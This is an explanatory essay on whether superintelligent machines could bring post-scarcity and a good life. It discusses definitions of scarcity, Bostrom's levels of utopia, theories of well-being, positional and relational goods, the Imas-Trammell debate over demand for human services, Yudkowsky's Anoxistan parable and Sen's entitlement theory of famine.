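# Post-scarcity with superintelligent machines: whether abundance is enough and what a good society would need

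## What scarcity, post-scarcity and a good life mean

Post-scarcity is an imagined economy in which machines make most goods in abundance with very little human labour, so that everyone can have them cheaply or for free. The idea is older than the computer, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived discussion of it. Superintelligent machines, which would outperform people at practically every mental and physical task, could in principle do all the work of an economy, including designing and building more machines.

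Such an economy raises two questions. The first is whether it would end scarcity, since some things would stay limited however much the machines produced, and the machines' owners might not share the output. The second is whether people would live well in it. Someone who lacks nothing material may still want to be useful, to accomplish something difficult or to have a say in how society runs. Economists have worked on the first question and moral philosophers on the second, and both give some ordinary words strict meanings.

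### Scarcity

In everyday speech scarcity means shortage, but economists use the word more broadly. Lionel Robbins defined economics in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Susan Howson writes in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance* that this is still the most widely used definition of economics.

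Robbins had four conditions in mind: people have more than one end, their time and means are limited, the same means can serve different ends, and some ends matter more to them than others. When all four hold, using an hour or a ton of steel for one purpose means giving up another use of it, so people have to choose. Scarcity means having to give up one thing to get more of another, and it can exist even if nobody is poor. As a rough test, a good is scarce if, at a price of zero, people would want more of it than there is. By this test, gold is scarce but ordinary air is not, although nobody can live without air.

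Recorded music shows how scarcity can persist amid plenty. A subscriber to a streaming service can choose among millions of recordings, and one more play costs her nothing extra. Two centuries ago she would have had to wait for an orchestra to come to town. But if she has two free hours this evening, she can hear only two hours of music, and she cannot spend those same hours with a friend who is going through a divorce. Her time is still scarce, however many recordings the service adds.

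Deprivation, the lack of things a person needs, is different from scarcity. A family without food suffers deprivation, and machines that grew and delivered enough food would end it. A billionaire suffers no deprivation but still faces scarcity whenever two engagements fall on the same day. Deprivation can also continue when there is enough to go round, because some people cannot pay or because whoever controls the supply holds it back. So when somebody predicts the end of scarcity, it is worth checking which condition they mean. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a paper on the economics of machines with general human-level intelligence, flatly denies that scarcity in the economist's sense will ever end, a claim that is compatible with the end of hunger. The paper argues that a positive price is a sign that a resource has rival uses, and that the concept of scarcity stays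 useful for as long as such trade-offs exist.

### A short history of post-scarcity

Karl Marx did not use the term "post-scarcity", but later commentators have applied it to the "Fragment on Machines", a passage in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks from 1857 and 1858. Marx argued there that automation could reduce the labour a society needs to a minimum, giving everybody free time for artistic and scientific development. He did not expect this to happen under capitalism. In his account, profit comes from surplus labour, the work people do beyond what is needed to support themselves, so an owner who saves labour time has a reason to use it for more surplus labour and little reason to turn it into leisure. Some readers think Marx believed at this stage that automation alone would end capitalism, and that he had abandoned this belief by the time he wrote *Capital*.

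The British economist John Maynard Keynes had more faith in growth. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", he predicted that within a century people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times richer and might work fifteen hours a week. The "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, would be nearly solved, though he made an exception for the wish to be better off than other people. He also warned that humanity would lose its traditional purpose along with the economic problem. *A World of Views* (2014), an essay on possible post-human societies, connects this warning with the disorientation of a society that reaches abundance but still behaves as if it were poor.

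The forecast about income has held up much better than the one about hours. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a rough estimate that people work perhaps 25% less than they did when Keynes wrote. He argues that hours did not fall further because people took most of the gains from higher productivity as consumption, a good part of it in competition with their neighbours. The desire to consume more may not keep people working once machines are superintelligent because, as Bostrom argues in the same interview, wanting more money leads a person to work more only if somebody will pay for the work. If machines do nearly everything better and more cheaply, people may be unemployed however much they want to earn.

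The term reached a political readership with *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, a 1971 collection of essays by the American anarchist Murray Bookchin. Bookchin held that industrial societies already had the productive capacity for a free society but had used it for profit, at the expense of human needs and the natural world. He therefore thought that liberation no longer required further accumulation of capital, and that scarcity could no longer excuse the state and social hierarchy. He wanted self-governing communities to use technology within ecological limits. Like Marx, and unlike Keynes, he thought that who controls production matters at least as much as how much is produced.

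Many people now know the idea of post-scarcity from science fiction, above all from *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a civilisation that has automated all production and does not use money. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* traces an influential belief in Silicon Valley to these works. It gives the usual definition of post-scarcity as a hypothetical condition in which any goods required to meet human needs can be made in great abundance and are free to all. Because this definition covers only needs, a society could count as post-scarce while people still competed for concert tickets and houses by the sea. Writers disagree about whether that makes the test too generous.

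### Who promises abundance now

The boldest current promises of abundance come from the AI industry. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, in a column for *Arab News*, reports that Elon Musk and other prominent figures in the field say money could become largely irrelevant and work optional within a decade or so. As he reconstructs their argument, robots and superintelligent systems would work around the clock without wages, so supply would rise and prices would fall. The machines would also take over people's jobs, so governments or companies would have to pay everyone a dividend. Some observers imagine this dividend rising towards a million dollars a year per person by 2040 in the richest scenarios. Rafizadeh finds it plausible that supply would rise and prices would fall, but doubts that money would lose its importance, because people would still compare themselves with others. Musk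 has an interest in the forecast because his companies develop both robots and AI models. *Optimising for Flourishing* (August 2026), an academic paper, describes economies as moving from scarcity towards "relative abundance" as intelligence itself becomes plentiful. The paper assumes this shift in order to propose new measures of economic success, so it is not evidence that the shift is under way.

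No existing machine is superintelligent. The strongest AI models of 2026 match or beat experts at many tasks that a person can do at a computer, but people still set the models' goals and have to check much of their output. Robots are further behind, and the robot nurses and farmhands described in forecasts do not exist yet. People disagree about how long it will take to build superintelligent machines, but the philosophical questions do not depend on the date.

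### Bostrom's ladder of utopias

The word "post-scarcity" covers only part of what superintelligent machines might change. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, then considers what would be left for anyone to do. He sorts imagined ideal societies into five kinds, each more radically different from present life than the last. Smith lists them in order in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a review of the book.

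The first is a utopia of governance and culture. Its laws and customs are better than ours, whether on a feminist, Marxist or other pattern, but its people still face ordinary material limits. Plato's *Republic* and Thomas More's *Utopia* are of this type. The second is the post-scarcity utopia, where resources are abundant but people still have to work to use them. The old example is the Land of Cockaigne, a medieval peasants' paradise. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* describes it as having walls made of sausages and skies that rained cheese. The third is the post-work utopia, where nobody has to sell their labour, although Smith notes that some people might keep working for status.

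The fourth rung is what Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In a post-work society, people still have practical reasons to do things outside a job. A retired man with a good pension has reasons to go running, study Italian and brush his teeth, since nothing else will make him fit, teach him the language or keep his teeth. In a post-instrumental society, he would lose those reasons too. Hammerton's (2024) scholarly review, which shares the book's title, *Deep Utopia*, lists some of Bostrom's examples of technologies that would remove them, such as tiny robots that condition the body during sleep and brain editing that installs knowledge without study. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and this wider loss "deep redundancy", and he spends most of the book on the second. He allows a few exceptions, such as a child's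 drawing, which has a value to the child's parents that a better drawing by a machine would not have.

The highest level is the plastic utopia, in which people can reshape human nature, including their bodies, abilities and moods. Someone bored by idleness could change her surroundings or have her capacity for boredom removed. Governments don't have to decide anything close to this at present. Bostrom defends discussing such extreme cases on the grounds that they help to separate values that normally occur together. For example, we exercise for health and perhaps also because we admire effort, and we can tell how much we value the effort only when we can be healthy without it.

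Reviewers draw the line between shallow and deep utopias in different places. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes shallow utopias as societies that still have scarcity and sickness but handle them better. Hammerton also counts post-scarcity and post-work societies as shallower conceptions. Smith makes the more serious complaint that Bostrom mostly neglects class and leaves open for whom the utopia would exist. Bostrom partly answers this by assuming at the outset that the technology is used well, but much depends on that assumption. The technology of the fourth rung does not guarantee the good government of the first, and a society could have machines capable of doing everything while a small group decided who benefited from them. The ladder is useful for describing how much human effort a society still needs, but reaching one rung does not secure the ones beneath it.

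### Three theories of well-being

Whether life on one of the higher rungs would be good depends partly on what makes any life good for the person living it. Philosophers call this well-being, and many follow the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 divided theories of it into three families. "Flourishing" is a related word for living well as a whole, and it usually means more than feeling good.

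Hedonism is the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person and pain the only thing bad. Pleasure here includes quiet contentment and delight in music as well as bodily enjoyment. Work, friendship and success matter only for how they make people feel. On this theory, a life of effortless plenty is excellent if it feels good, and boredom or a sense of uselessness counts against it only as an unpleasant feeling. Many philosophers reject hedonism because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user any experience she likes while she believes it is real. If she would have reason to refuse it, something besides experience seems to matter. Bostrom is more sympathetic to pleasure than most. In the interview with Clearer Thinking, he suggested that it might be the most important single ingredient of a future life, though he would add others,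 such as the appreciation of beauty.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The desire has to come true, so a man who wants a faithful wife does not get what he wants if she successfully deceives him for thirty years, however satisfied he feels. Most defenders restrict the theory to desires that a person would keep if she knew the relevant facts. Effortless plenty is then good for people who want comfort and leisure, but may be poor for someone whose deepest wish is that others should need her. The plastic utopia is a problem for this theory because one way to satisfy such a person is to edit her wish. A defender has to say whether that would improve her life or replace it with a different life whose desires are easier to satisfy.

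Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Lists commonly include knowledge, friendship, achievement and agency (the power to form one's own aims and make a difference by acting on them), and most also include pleasure. If achievement and agency belong on the list, a life of effortless plenty can be pleasant and give a person everything she asked for, yet still lack something important. Critics object that someone has to decide what goes on the list, and that it seems high-handed to tell a contented person that her life lacks something she has never wanted. Defenders reply that we already think a contented person's life lacks something if her friends are all secretly laughing at her.

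Ending hunger and painful disease can count as good on all three theories, and Bostrom thinks that removing such evils might be reason enough to want the machines. The theories differ on what else a life needs once those evils are gone. Anyone who thinks that several things matter also needs a way to compare them, and Hammerton finds Bostrom's case incomplete because it lacks one. Bostrom argues that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for a loss of meaning in deep utopia, but he does not say how much pleasure or beauty would make up for how much lost meaning.

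## What stays scarce when machines make almost everything

Superintelligent machines could make almost any manufactured good cheap, but people also want things that no factory can produce, such as shoreline on a particular lake or more of a friend's time. These things stay scarce for different reasons, and the reasons affect how large a part of the economy they could become once everything else is cheap.

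### Positional goods

In the essay that predicted a fifteen-hour work week, Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above others. Hunger is an absolute need, while the wish to own the largest house in the street is a relative one. He thought growth could satisfy absolute needs but that relative ones might have no limit, because the level a person has to rise above goes up as society gets richer.

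*Social Limits to Growth* (1976), by the economist Fred Hirsch, built a theory on a similar distinction and introduced the term "positional good" for a good whose value depends on others having less of it. Rank is the clearest example, since only ten people in a hundred can be in the top tenth. Hirsch also included goods that crowding spoils, such as a quiet place in the country, and education as a way of getting ahead. A degree helps a candidate stand out as long as the other candidates don't have one. If everyone gets a degree, selectors can ask for a higher one, and everyone has studied longer without getting ahead of anyone else. Even if machines taught the whole population superbly for free, the number of top places would stay the same.

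Suppose, for example, that 100 households all want to live beside a lake with room for ten houses. Each household has an income of 100 units of manufactured goods a year, and they differ in how much they would give up for a house. The ten keenest households outbid the rest, and the yearly rent settles just above the most that the eleventh would pay, say 40 units. Machines then make every household 100 times richer in manufactured goods. The eleventh household can now offer 4,000 units, but the ten above it can raise their bids in the same proportion. The rent rises to about 4,000 units, and 90 households still go without. If people have so many goods that they hardly care about having more, they will offer an even larger share of their income, and the rent will rise more than a hundredfold. The extra rent goes to whoever owns the houses.

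A government could hold a lottery instead of an auction, or it could give each household a turn of 36 or 37 days a year. Either might be fairer, but on any given night 90 households would still be sleeping somewhere else. Machines could also dig new lakes, which would satisfy people who only want water outside the window, but not a family that wants this lake because the grandparents lived there. Building 90 more houses on the original shore would make room for everybody but spoil the quiet that many of them came for. More manufactured goods will not get the 90 disappointed households one of the original houses, whether or not their society deserves the name "post-scarcity".

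Competition can also use up the machines' output without making anyone better off. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), the economist Philip Trammell describes "contest goods", whose value to their users depends mainly on how they compare with what rivals have. His examples include weapons, cybersecurity, marketing and legal services. If both sides in a lawsuit buy a hundred times as much legal work, neither gains an advantage. The share of the economy that goes to such contests depends on whether extra spending still affects who wins. Once both sides in a lawsuit have prepared thoroughly, the evidence may decide the result, so further spending is useless and the legal share of the economy falls. In a war between very large forces, the side that spends more may almost always win, so both sides have reason to keep spending however rich they become, and the military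 share can keep growing.

### Land, unique objects, energy and computation

Some goods stay scarce because nobody can make more of them, even if nobody cares about rank. Trammell's list includes natural beaches and historical artefacts. A machine could copy the *Mona Lisa* atom by atom, but Leonardo would not have painted the copy. Trammell values the original at about $900 million and thinks this may exceed the value of all its prints and replicas combined. His list also includes goods that are scarce only temporarily or only by law, such as new inventions that nobody can mass-produce yet and patented products. A society could make patented products less scarce by shortening patents.

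Machines can build more power stations and chips, but energy and computing power remain scarce in Robbins's sense as long as they have rival uses. Computing time used to search for new drugs can't also be used to design buildings, and every extra computation needs energy and gives off heat. It is harder to predict how expensive computing will be. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell offered a gloomy reading of Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing to get cheaper. On this reading, the value of a computation halved every 18 months because people were running out of valuable things to do with it. Patel pointed out that one widely used AI chip, the H100, now costs more to rent than three years ago, although better chips exist and the world has far more computing power in total. Smarter AI models now do more valuable work on the old chips. If new uses keep appearing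 at this rate, computing could stay expensive even as the supply grows enormously.

Population growth could make even ordinary resources scarce again. A population that grows by 1% a year doubles about every 70 years. At that rate, eight billion people would become roughly 170 trillion after 1,000 years, an increase of about 21,000 times. People might settle other planets, but nothing travels faster than light, so the region they can reach is at most a sphere whose radius grows at a constant rate. Its volume grows with the cube of time, so it becomes eight times as large when the elapsed time doubles.

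At first the sphere's volume grows faster than the population. Its yearly growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years since the expansion began, so it grows by 3% a year after 100 years and by 1% after 300, the same rate as the population. From then on, the space per person shrinks every year. Between the years 1,000 and 2,000, the volume grows 8-fold and the population 21,000-fold, so each person has about 2,600 times less space. The same holds for matter and energy if they are spread evenly through space, and better machines don't help because the speed of light sets the limit.

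Unlike the shortage of lakeside houses, this scarcity is avoidable, since a population that stops growing never reaches the limit. Birth rates have fallen in most rich countries, and Trammell mentions a possible reason why abundance might lower them further, which is that raising a child is about as enjoyable as it ever was while other ways to spend time keep getting better. But if medicine greatly lengthened lives, a population could keep growing even with few births. Trammell also considers people who would use their wealth to create happy artificial minds because they think each one makes the world better. These minds would also need energy and space, and their number could grow by much more than 1% a year.

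### Other people's time and attention

A relational good is one that people value partly because a particular person, or simply a human, provides it. Examples include a mother's visit and a football match between human players. Machines might imitate either perfectly without supplying what people wanted.

Human attention is limited because every hour that someone receives is an hour that someone else gives. Suppose 100 people each write an hour-long play and want 50 of the others to watch it. That would take 5,000 hours of attention, or an average of 50 hours from each person. Freedom from work would give them more time to watch plays, but never more than 24 hours a day. If each wanted an audience of a million, most would have to go without, because people can't on average receive more hours of attention than they give. A machine audience would solve the problem for playwrights who didn't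 mind whether their audience was human.

### Imas's argument about human services

Some economists think people will spend more of their money on work done by other people as machines make everything else cheap. *What will be scarce?*, a 2026 essay by Alex Imas, gives the most detailed version of this argument. Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind.

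Imas argues that when machines make commodities at very low cost, prices fall and people become richer in real terms, even if their pay in dollars hasn't changed. Richer people don't increase their spending on everything equally, because they soon have enough of some things. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were on farms, and now fewer than 2% are, although Americans eat at least as much as before. As farming became more productive, food took a smaller share of people's budgets, and spending and jobs moved to manufacturing and then to services. Imas expects AI to cause a similar move into what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement.

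Imagine a household spends $80 on manufactured goods and $20 on human services. If machines cut the price of the goods by 90%, the same purchases will cost $28, leaving $72 to spend. If the household splits this equally between more goods and more services, it will have five and a half times as many goods as before, but services will rise from 20% to 56% of its budget. If the number of people offering services can't grow to match, the price of services will go up, and their share of the budget may rise further. Economists call this rise in the relative price of hard-to-automate services Baumol's cost disease. Imas sees it as good news here because it would keep people in paid work.

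He does not expect everyone to become an artist. In an interview with Nick Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, he called performers and art "red herrings" and pointed instead to nurses, teachers and baristas. A doctor might leave diagnosis and paperwork to machines and spend her time explaining results and comforting the patient. He claims that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies, but accepts that wages may shrink as a share of all income and that land, energy and computing may absorb a great deal of that income.

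To argue that people spend differently as their incomes rise, Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Danial Lashkari, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. They built a model in which people's tastes change as they get richer, and it reproduces the decline of agriculture, the rise and fall of manufacturing and the long rise of services. By Imas's account, they attribute over 75% of these shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He adds that in a 2022 survey the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, with larger gaps for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

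These figures support the claim that richer people want different things, but they are weak evidence that people want humans to provide them. In the period the model covers, machines could not teach a class or nurse a patient, so anyone who wanted those services had to pay a person. A family that spends heavily on restaurants may want a human waiter, or it may like good food that somebody else has cooked. To tell which, economists would need to know how much extra customers pay for a human when a machine does the job equally well. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected such data.

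### Experiments on exclusion and human-made goods

Imas thinks demand for human-made goods will be hard to satisfy because part of their appeal is that other people can't have them. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested this kind of appeal in four experiments.

In the first experiment, 118 people in a laboratory could bid for a T-shirt that the researchers had designed for the study. In some sessions everyone could bid, while in others the experimenter rolled a die in front of the group and barred one to three people at random. There were enough shirts for everyone, so the remaining bidders had no reason to fear a shortage. Their median bid was $5, compared with $2.50 when nobody was barred. In the second experiment, 274 people took part in auctions with a single shirt in each session. Barring people at random raised the average bid by about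 78 cents, even though the remaining bidders had fewer rivals. When the experimenter barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, bids stayed much closer to the ordinary level.

In the third experiment, 446 online participants each offered a price for a print of a painting by one of the researchers, knowing that one, two or three other people might lose the chance to buy it. Some participants learned that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. Their offers averaged about $3.67 when one person might miss out and 68 cents more when three might. Offers did not change significantly among participants who learned that the others wanted it no more than they did. In the last experiment, 100 people priced the same print, and the median offer rose from $4 to $6 if 40 of them, chosen at random, would be unable to buy it.

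Willingness to pay for the T-shirts "roughly doubled" under exclusion, as Imas writes in his essay. He also writes that it nearly doubled again in the experiment that traced demand, but the rise across all participants there was 50%. The near-doubling, from $5 to $9, appeared only among the 53% who offered more when others lost out. A quarter of participants didn't change their offers, and 22% offered less. The sums were small, and a taste for a rare T-shirt may be a poor guide to how people would spend most of a large income. Still, the experiments give good evidence that many people value a thing more when others want it and can't have it, even if nobody can see that they own it.

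Imas links this taste to human work through a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more when there was only one copy instead of many, and an AI-made print 21% more. He thinks people see anything made with AI as endlessly reproducible, whatever they are told about the number of copies. He made a stronger claim to Patel, that the number of copies made no difference to the price of the AI print. But by the essay's figures, even machine-made objects gain value from being rare, so human makers would have an advantage in selling exclusivity but not a monopoly.

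Other studies leave some doubt about whether people will pay for what they say they prefer. In the 16 experiments of *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, with 27,491 participants, people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, also found lower ratings when they told some of their 654 participants that a short story was AI-generated. But those participants were willing to pay and work just as much as the others to finish reading it. A story is easy to copy whoever wrote it, so this result doesn't contradict the experiment with art prints, but it suggests that a low opinion of machine-made work won't always lead people to buy the human version.

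### Trammell's agreements and doubts

Trammell agrees that even a mild preference for human services could, in principle, keep people's share of income high. He shows this with a formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so this consumer has no strong preference for human services. But each further machine-made good adds much less satisfaction than the one before, while the number of people limits the supply of human services. If prices reflect what one more unit is worth to the consumer, and L stays at 1, human services take up about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

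He doubts that the real economy will follow the formula, partly because things besides human labour also stay scarce, including the beaches and artefacts on his list, and people may spend their money on those instead. He notes that mining already accounts for 1.2% of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%.

Time is another obstacle. When people needed human labour to make a chair, they could enjoy the chair without spending time with the carpenter. If labour has only the human touch left to offer, customers have to spend time on it to enjoy it. Someone with far better machine-made entertainment available may turn down a pleasant evening of amateur theatre even if the tickets are free. In Trammell's formal version, the consumer gives up human entertainment entirely once the machine-made kind is better per hour. This result depends on his assumption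 that the tenth hour of machine entertainment in a day is as good as the first. Someone who tires of it might still go to the theatre at the weekend.

Trammell puts most weight on new products. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reasons that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and will spend all their further income on singers, since nobody can automate a song. Today people spend almost none of their income on singers, largely because inventors came up with cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace. He finds the same pattern in soft drinks, where original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth now, although people still recognise and like it, because other companies kept inventing alternatives. Intelligent machines could invent new products much faster than people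 ever did.

Imas argues that the decline of crafts doesn't show what people will buy once the basics cost almost nothing, because machine-made shirts and chairs displaced craftsmen when most households were too poor to pay extra for a person's involvement. Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that we are already hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, yet the share we spend on human performers is still about zero. Performers are a small part of the sector Imas means, which also includes teaching and nursing, but the comment does weaken his use of today's billionaires as a guide to future demand. Billionaires choose handmade clothes and private chefs from the products on sale now, so their tastes don't show what they would want if machines kept inventing new ones.

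Imas and Trammell disagree about how large a share of the economy human work will keep, but some things will stay scarce whoever is right. If Imas is right, the human services that people want will remain expensive. If Trammell is right, people may lose interest in many of those services but will still compete for land, rare objects and the newest inventions.

### Whether everyone can rank high somewhere

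Rank might seem less of a problem if people compete in different contests. A mediocre tennis player may be the best baker in her village, and people with more leisure could set up thousands of new clubs, sports and prizes. Arithmetic gives this some support. Someone who plays only one game will, on average, rank in the middle. If she plays four games and her abilities in them are unrelated, her best rank will on average be higher than that of 80% of players, and with nine games, 90%. If everyone cares only about their own best game, nearly everyone can rank well in it.

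But high rank is worth less if nobody else minds losing. In the third exclusion experiment, people paid extra for the print only when they could believe that those who missed out wanted it at least as much as they did. If status works the same way, the village baker's title pleases her because the other bakers wanted it. Each contest needs losers who care about losing, so they can't all console themselves by caring only about some other contest. New games also need an audience, and human attention is limited. People may also rank the games themselves, so that winning the lesser ones counts for little.

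Past societies where standing came mainly from relationships rather than work give little reason to expect that people would naturally spread out over many status games. Clara Collier describes several in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*. At the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, the duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life arguing over matters such as who could wear a certain ceremonial hat in the presence of dukes. In a Midwestern city in the 1980s, upper-class women who could have spent their time on almost anything sat on the boards of the same kinds of charities and belonged to the same exclusive clubs. But Collier picked cases that support her worries about a world without work, and she warns against treating Versailles as the inevitable result of leisure. The internet also makes it much easier to find companions for an obscure hobby than it was at Versailles.

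Her third case is more favourable to the idea of many small groups. In the 1950s, working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End cared little about their jobs and spent their evenings with relatives and old friends, where a good talker could win respect. These groups were warm and fairly equal, but they demanded conformity, and a boy who did too well at school might face merciless bullying. They gave their members a secure place among friends, which everyone can have at once, and discouraged them from trying to outdo one another. That could suit the many people who don't care much about being first. A chess club can also make all forty of its members welcome, but it has only one champion, and taking up bridge won't help a member whose heart is set on that title.

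## When abundance counts as post-scarcity

Social rank, attention and particular places stay scarce no matter how much machines produce. So "post-scarcity" has to mean something weaker than the end of every trade-off if it is to describe a society that could exist. Writers have suggested several weaker standards, and a society can meet one without meeting another.

### Five tests

The strictest standard for post-scarcity is that nobody has to give up anything to get a good. Meeting it would end scarcity in Robbins's sense, and economists mostly mention this standard to reject it. Time always has rival uses, so every society fails the standard, even one that nobody would complain about living in.

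Futurists usually apply a needs test instead. A society passes if everyone can easily meet their basic needs and satisfy a good share of their other wants. The test's weakness is that nobody has fixed how much "a good share" is.

In a 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, wrote that if people weren't poor, you wouldn't see them working 60 hours a week in jobs where they have to smile while the boss abuses them. A desperation test based on this description requires that nobody has to accept exhausting or humiliating terms to get something essential.

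The work test requires that nobody has to work to live. Marx came close to it in the third volume of *Capital*, where he wrote that the "realm of freedom" begins where work out of necessity stops. Supporters of an unconditional basic income want something similar. A person's situation can pass the work test and fail the desperation test, or the reverse. A nurse who needs her wages but likes her thirty-hour week has to work to live, but she isn't desperate. A man who lives on an allowance from a bullying uncle doesn't have to work, but he may have to put up with a lot of bullying to keep the money.

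Finally, a society might pass a wants test because people want no more than they can easily get. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins made the best-known case for this in "The Original Affluent Society", an essay in his 1972 book *Stone Age Economics*. He argued that people can close the gap between wants and means by producing much or by wanting little, and he thought hunter-gatherers had done the second. Nomads have to carry what they own, so a second cooking pot is a burden. Sahlins relied on Richard Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari, where adults spent roughly fifteen hours a week getting food, and on a study in northern Australia that found four or five hours a day.

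That evidence now looks weaker. When Lee later added toolmaking and housework, the !Kung total rose to more than forty hours a week. The Australian researchers had followed small groups for about two weeks at most. Sahlins also acknowledged that some foragers killed infants or abandoned old people who couldn't keep up, which seems inconsistent with affluence.

Even with better evidence, the wants test would have a problem, because people who can't have something often stop wanting it, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster calls wants shaped this way adaptive preferences. A government could pass the wants test by giving everyone porridge and a drug that made them content with it. A monk's modest wants may be good evidence that he lives well if he gave up his possessions after thinking it over, but the same wants are much weaker evidence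 in someone who has never had a choice.

### Anoxistan

Wanting less also has a limit, because people can't give up necessities such as air. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parable about an imaginary country called Anoxistan. The government gives anyone who can't afford better a 1,000-square-metre apartment, along with free healthy food and public transport, and everyone has closets full of clothes. But the atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide, and people have to buy their oxygen. The richest 1% can fill a whole house with breathable air. The middle class works forty hours a week for enough to live on, and a large underclass works sixty, often for horrible bosses. Poor people don't go hiking, because exercise uses too much oxygen, and parents take shallow breaths so that their children's brains will develop properly.

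Yudkowsky disputes the argument that poverty has largely disappeared from rich countries because the poor now own phones and several pairs of shoes. A medieval peasant had unlimited oxygen, which would make him extremely rich in Anoxistan, an imagined country where oxygen is scarce, yet he was still poor. Likewise, owning plenty of clothes doesn't show that a person has escaped poverty if she lacks something else she can't do without. Yudkowsky adds that productivity has risen a hundredfold since the days of peasant farming, yet many people still work to exhaustion for essentials. He suspects that some force keeps restoring poverty, though he admits he can't explain it, and he doubts that a basic income would overcome it.

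One reader of the essay objected that average working hours in the United States have fallen from about 2,000 a year in 1950 to about 1,760, and that being shouted at in a shop is better than getting black lung in a coal mine. Others noted that fewer than a tenth of American workers work sixty hours a week, and that the best-paid tenth work about four hours a week more than the worst-paid tenth. Long hours can also be a sign of ambition. If a family works extra shifts to visit Disneyland, measuring poverty by hours worked would imply that the invention of Disneyland made them poorer.

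These objections weaken Yudkowsky's historical claim more than his parable. The figures on hours are evidence against a force that keeps the same proportion of people in misery, and he gives no figures for how many workers are desperate. The Disneyland example shows that the test has to consider why people work long hours. But the objections don't affect the parable's basic point that plenty of most things can't make up for the lack of one essential.

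The point can be put as a formula:

security = the lowest value of (amount secured ÷ amount needed) across all essentials

Suppose an Anoxian has secured five times the food she needs, ten times the housing and nine tenths of the oxygen. Her security is the lowest of these ratios, 0.9. Averaging them gives 5.3, which hides her lack of oxygen. Doubling her food wouldn't raise her security, but a little more oxygen would bring it to 1. She can't trade her spare food for oxygen either. Goods lose exchange value as they become more abundant, and everyone in Anoxistan gets food free, so nobody will pay for hers.

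The formula is only an illustration, and it leaves out how a person gets what she has. An Anoxian who works sixty hours for a full supply of oxygen scores 1, the same as a neighbour who inherited hers, but the desperation test distinguishes the two cases.

Yudkowsky's doubts about a basic income are strongest for essentials whose supply can't easily grow. He expects San Francisco landlords to raise rents by the full amount of any payment. The lakeside rents rose in roughly this way when everybody got richer, because the lake had room for only ten houses. Where builders can add homes, competition between landlords should leave tenants with part of the money.

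A large American trial provides some evidence about bad bosses, but not about rents. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group, and they did not move into better jobs. The payments were temporary and too small to live on, so people may have had good reason to keep their jobs.

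### Why producing enough is not enough

Anoxistan is short of oxygen, so a machine that made more could help its people. In other cases, people die even though the supply is adequate. The Indian economist Amartya Sen studied such cases in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He argued that whether someone starves depends on her entitlements, meaning everything she can lawfully obtain with what she owns and what she can do. She may grow food, buy it with her wages or receive it from the state. If she can't get food in any of these ways, a full warehouse nearby won't save her, because the law protects the owner's right to the food inside.

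Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. Farm labourers could no longer buy enough food, and barbers and fishermen suffered too as their customers cut back. Some historians think plant disease destroyed far more of the rice crop than the official statistics showed, which would make Bengal a weaker example. Sen's other examples include the Bangladesh famine of 1974, when there was more food per head than in the years around it.

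Sen's account matters for an automated economy because most people's main entitlement is their labour. Suppose a day's wage buys ten kilograms of rice. Machines then cut the price by 80%, but competition from them cuts the wage by 90%. The day's wage now buys only five kilograms, even though rice is cheaper. If nobody will hire the worker, she can't buy any rice, however low the price.

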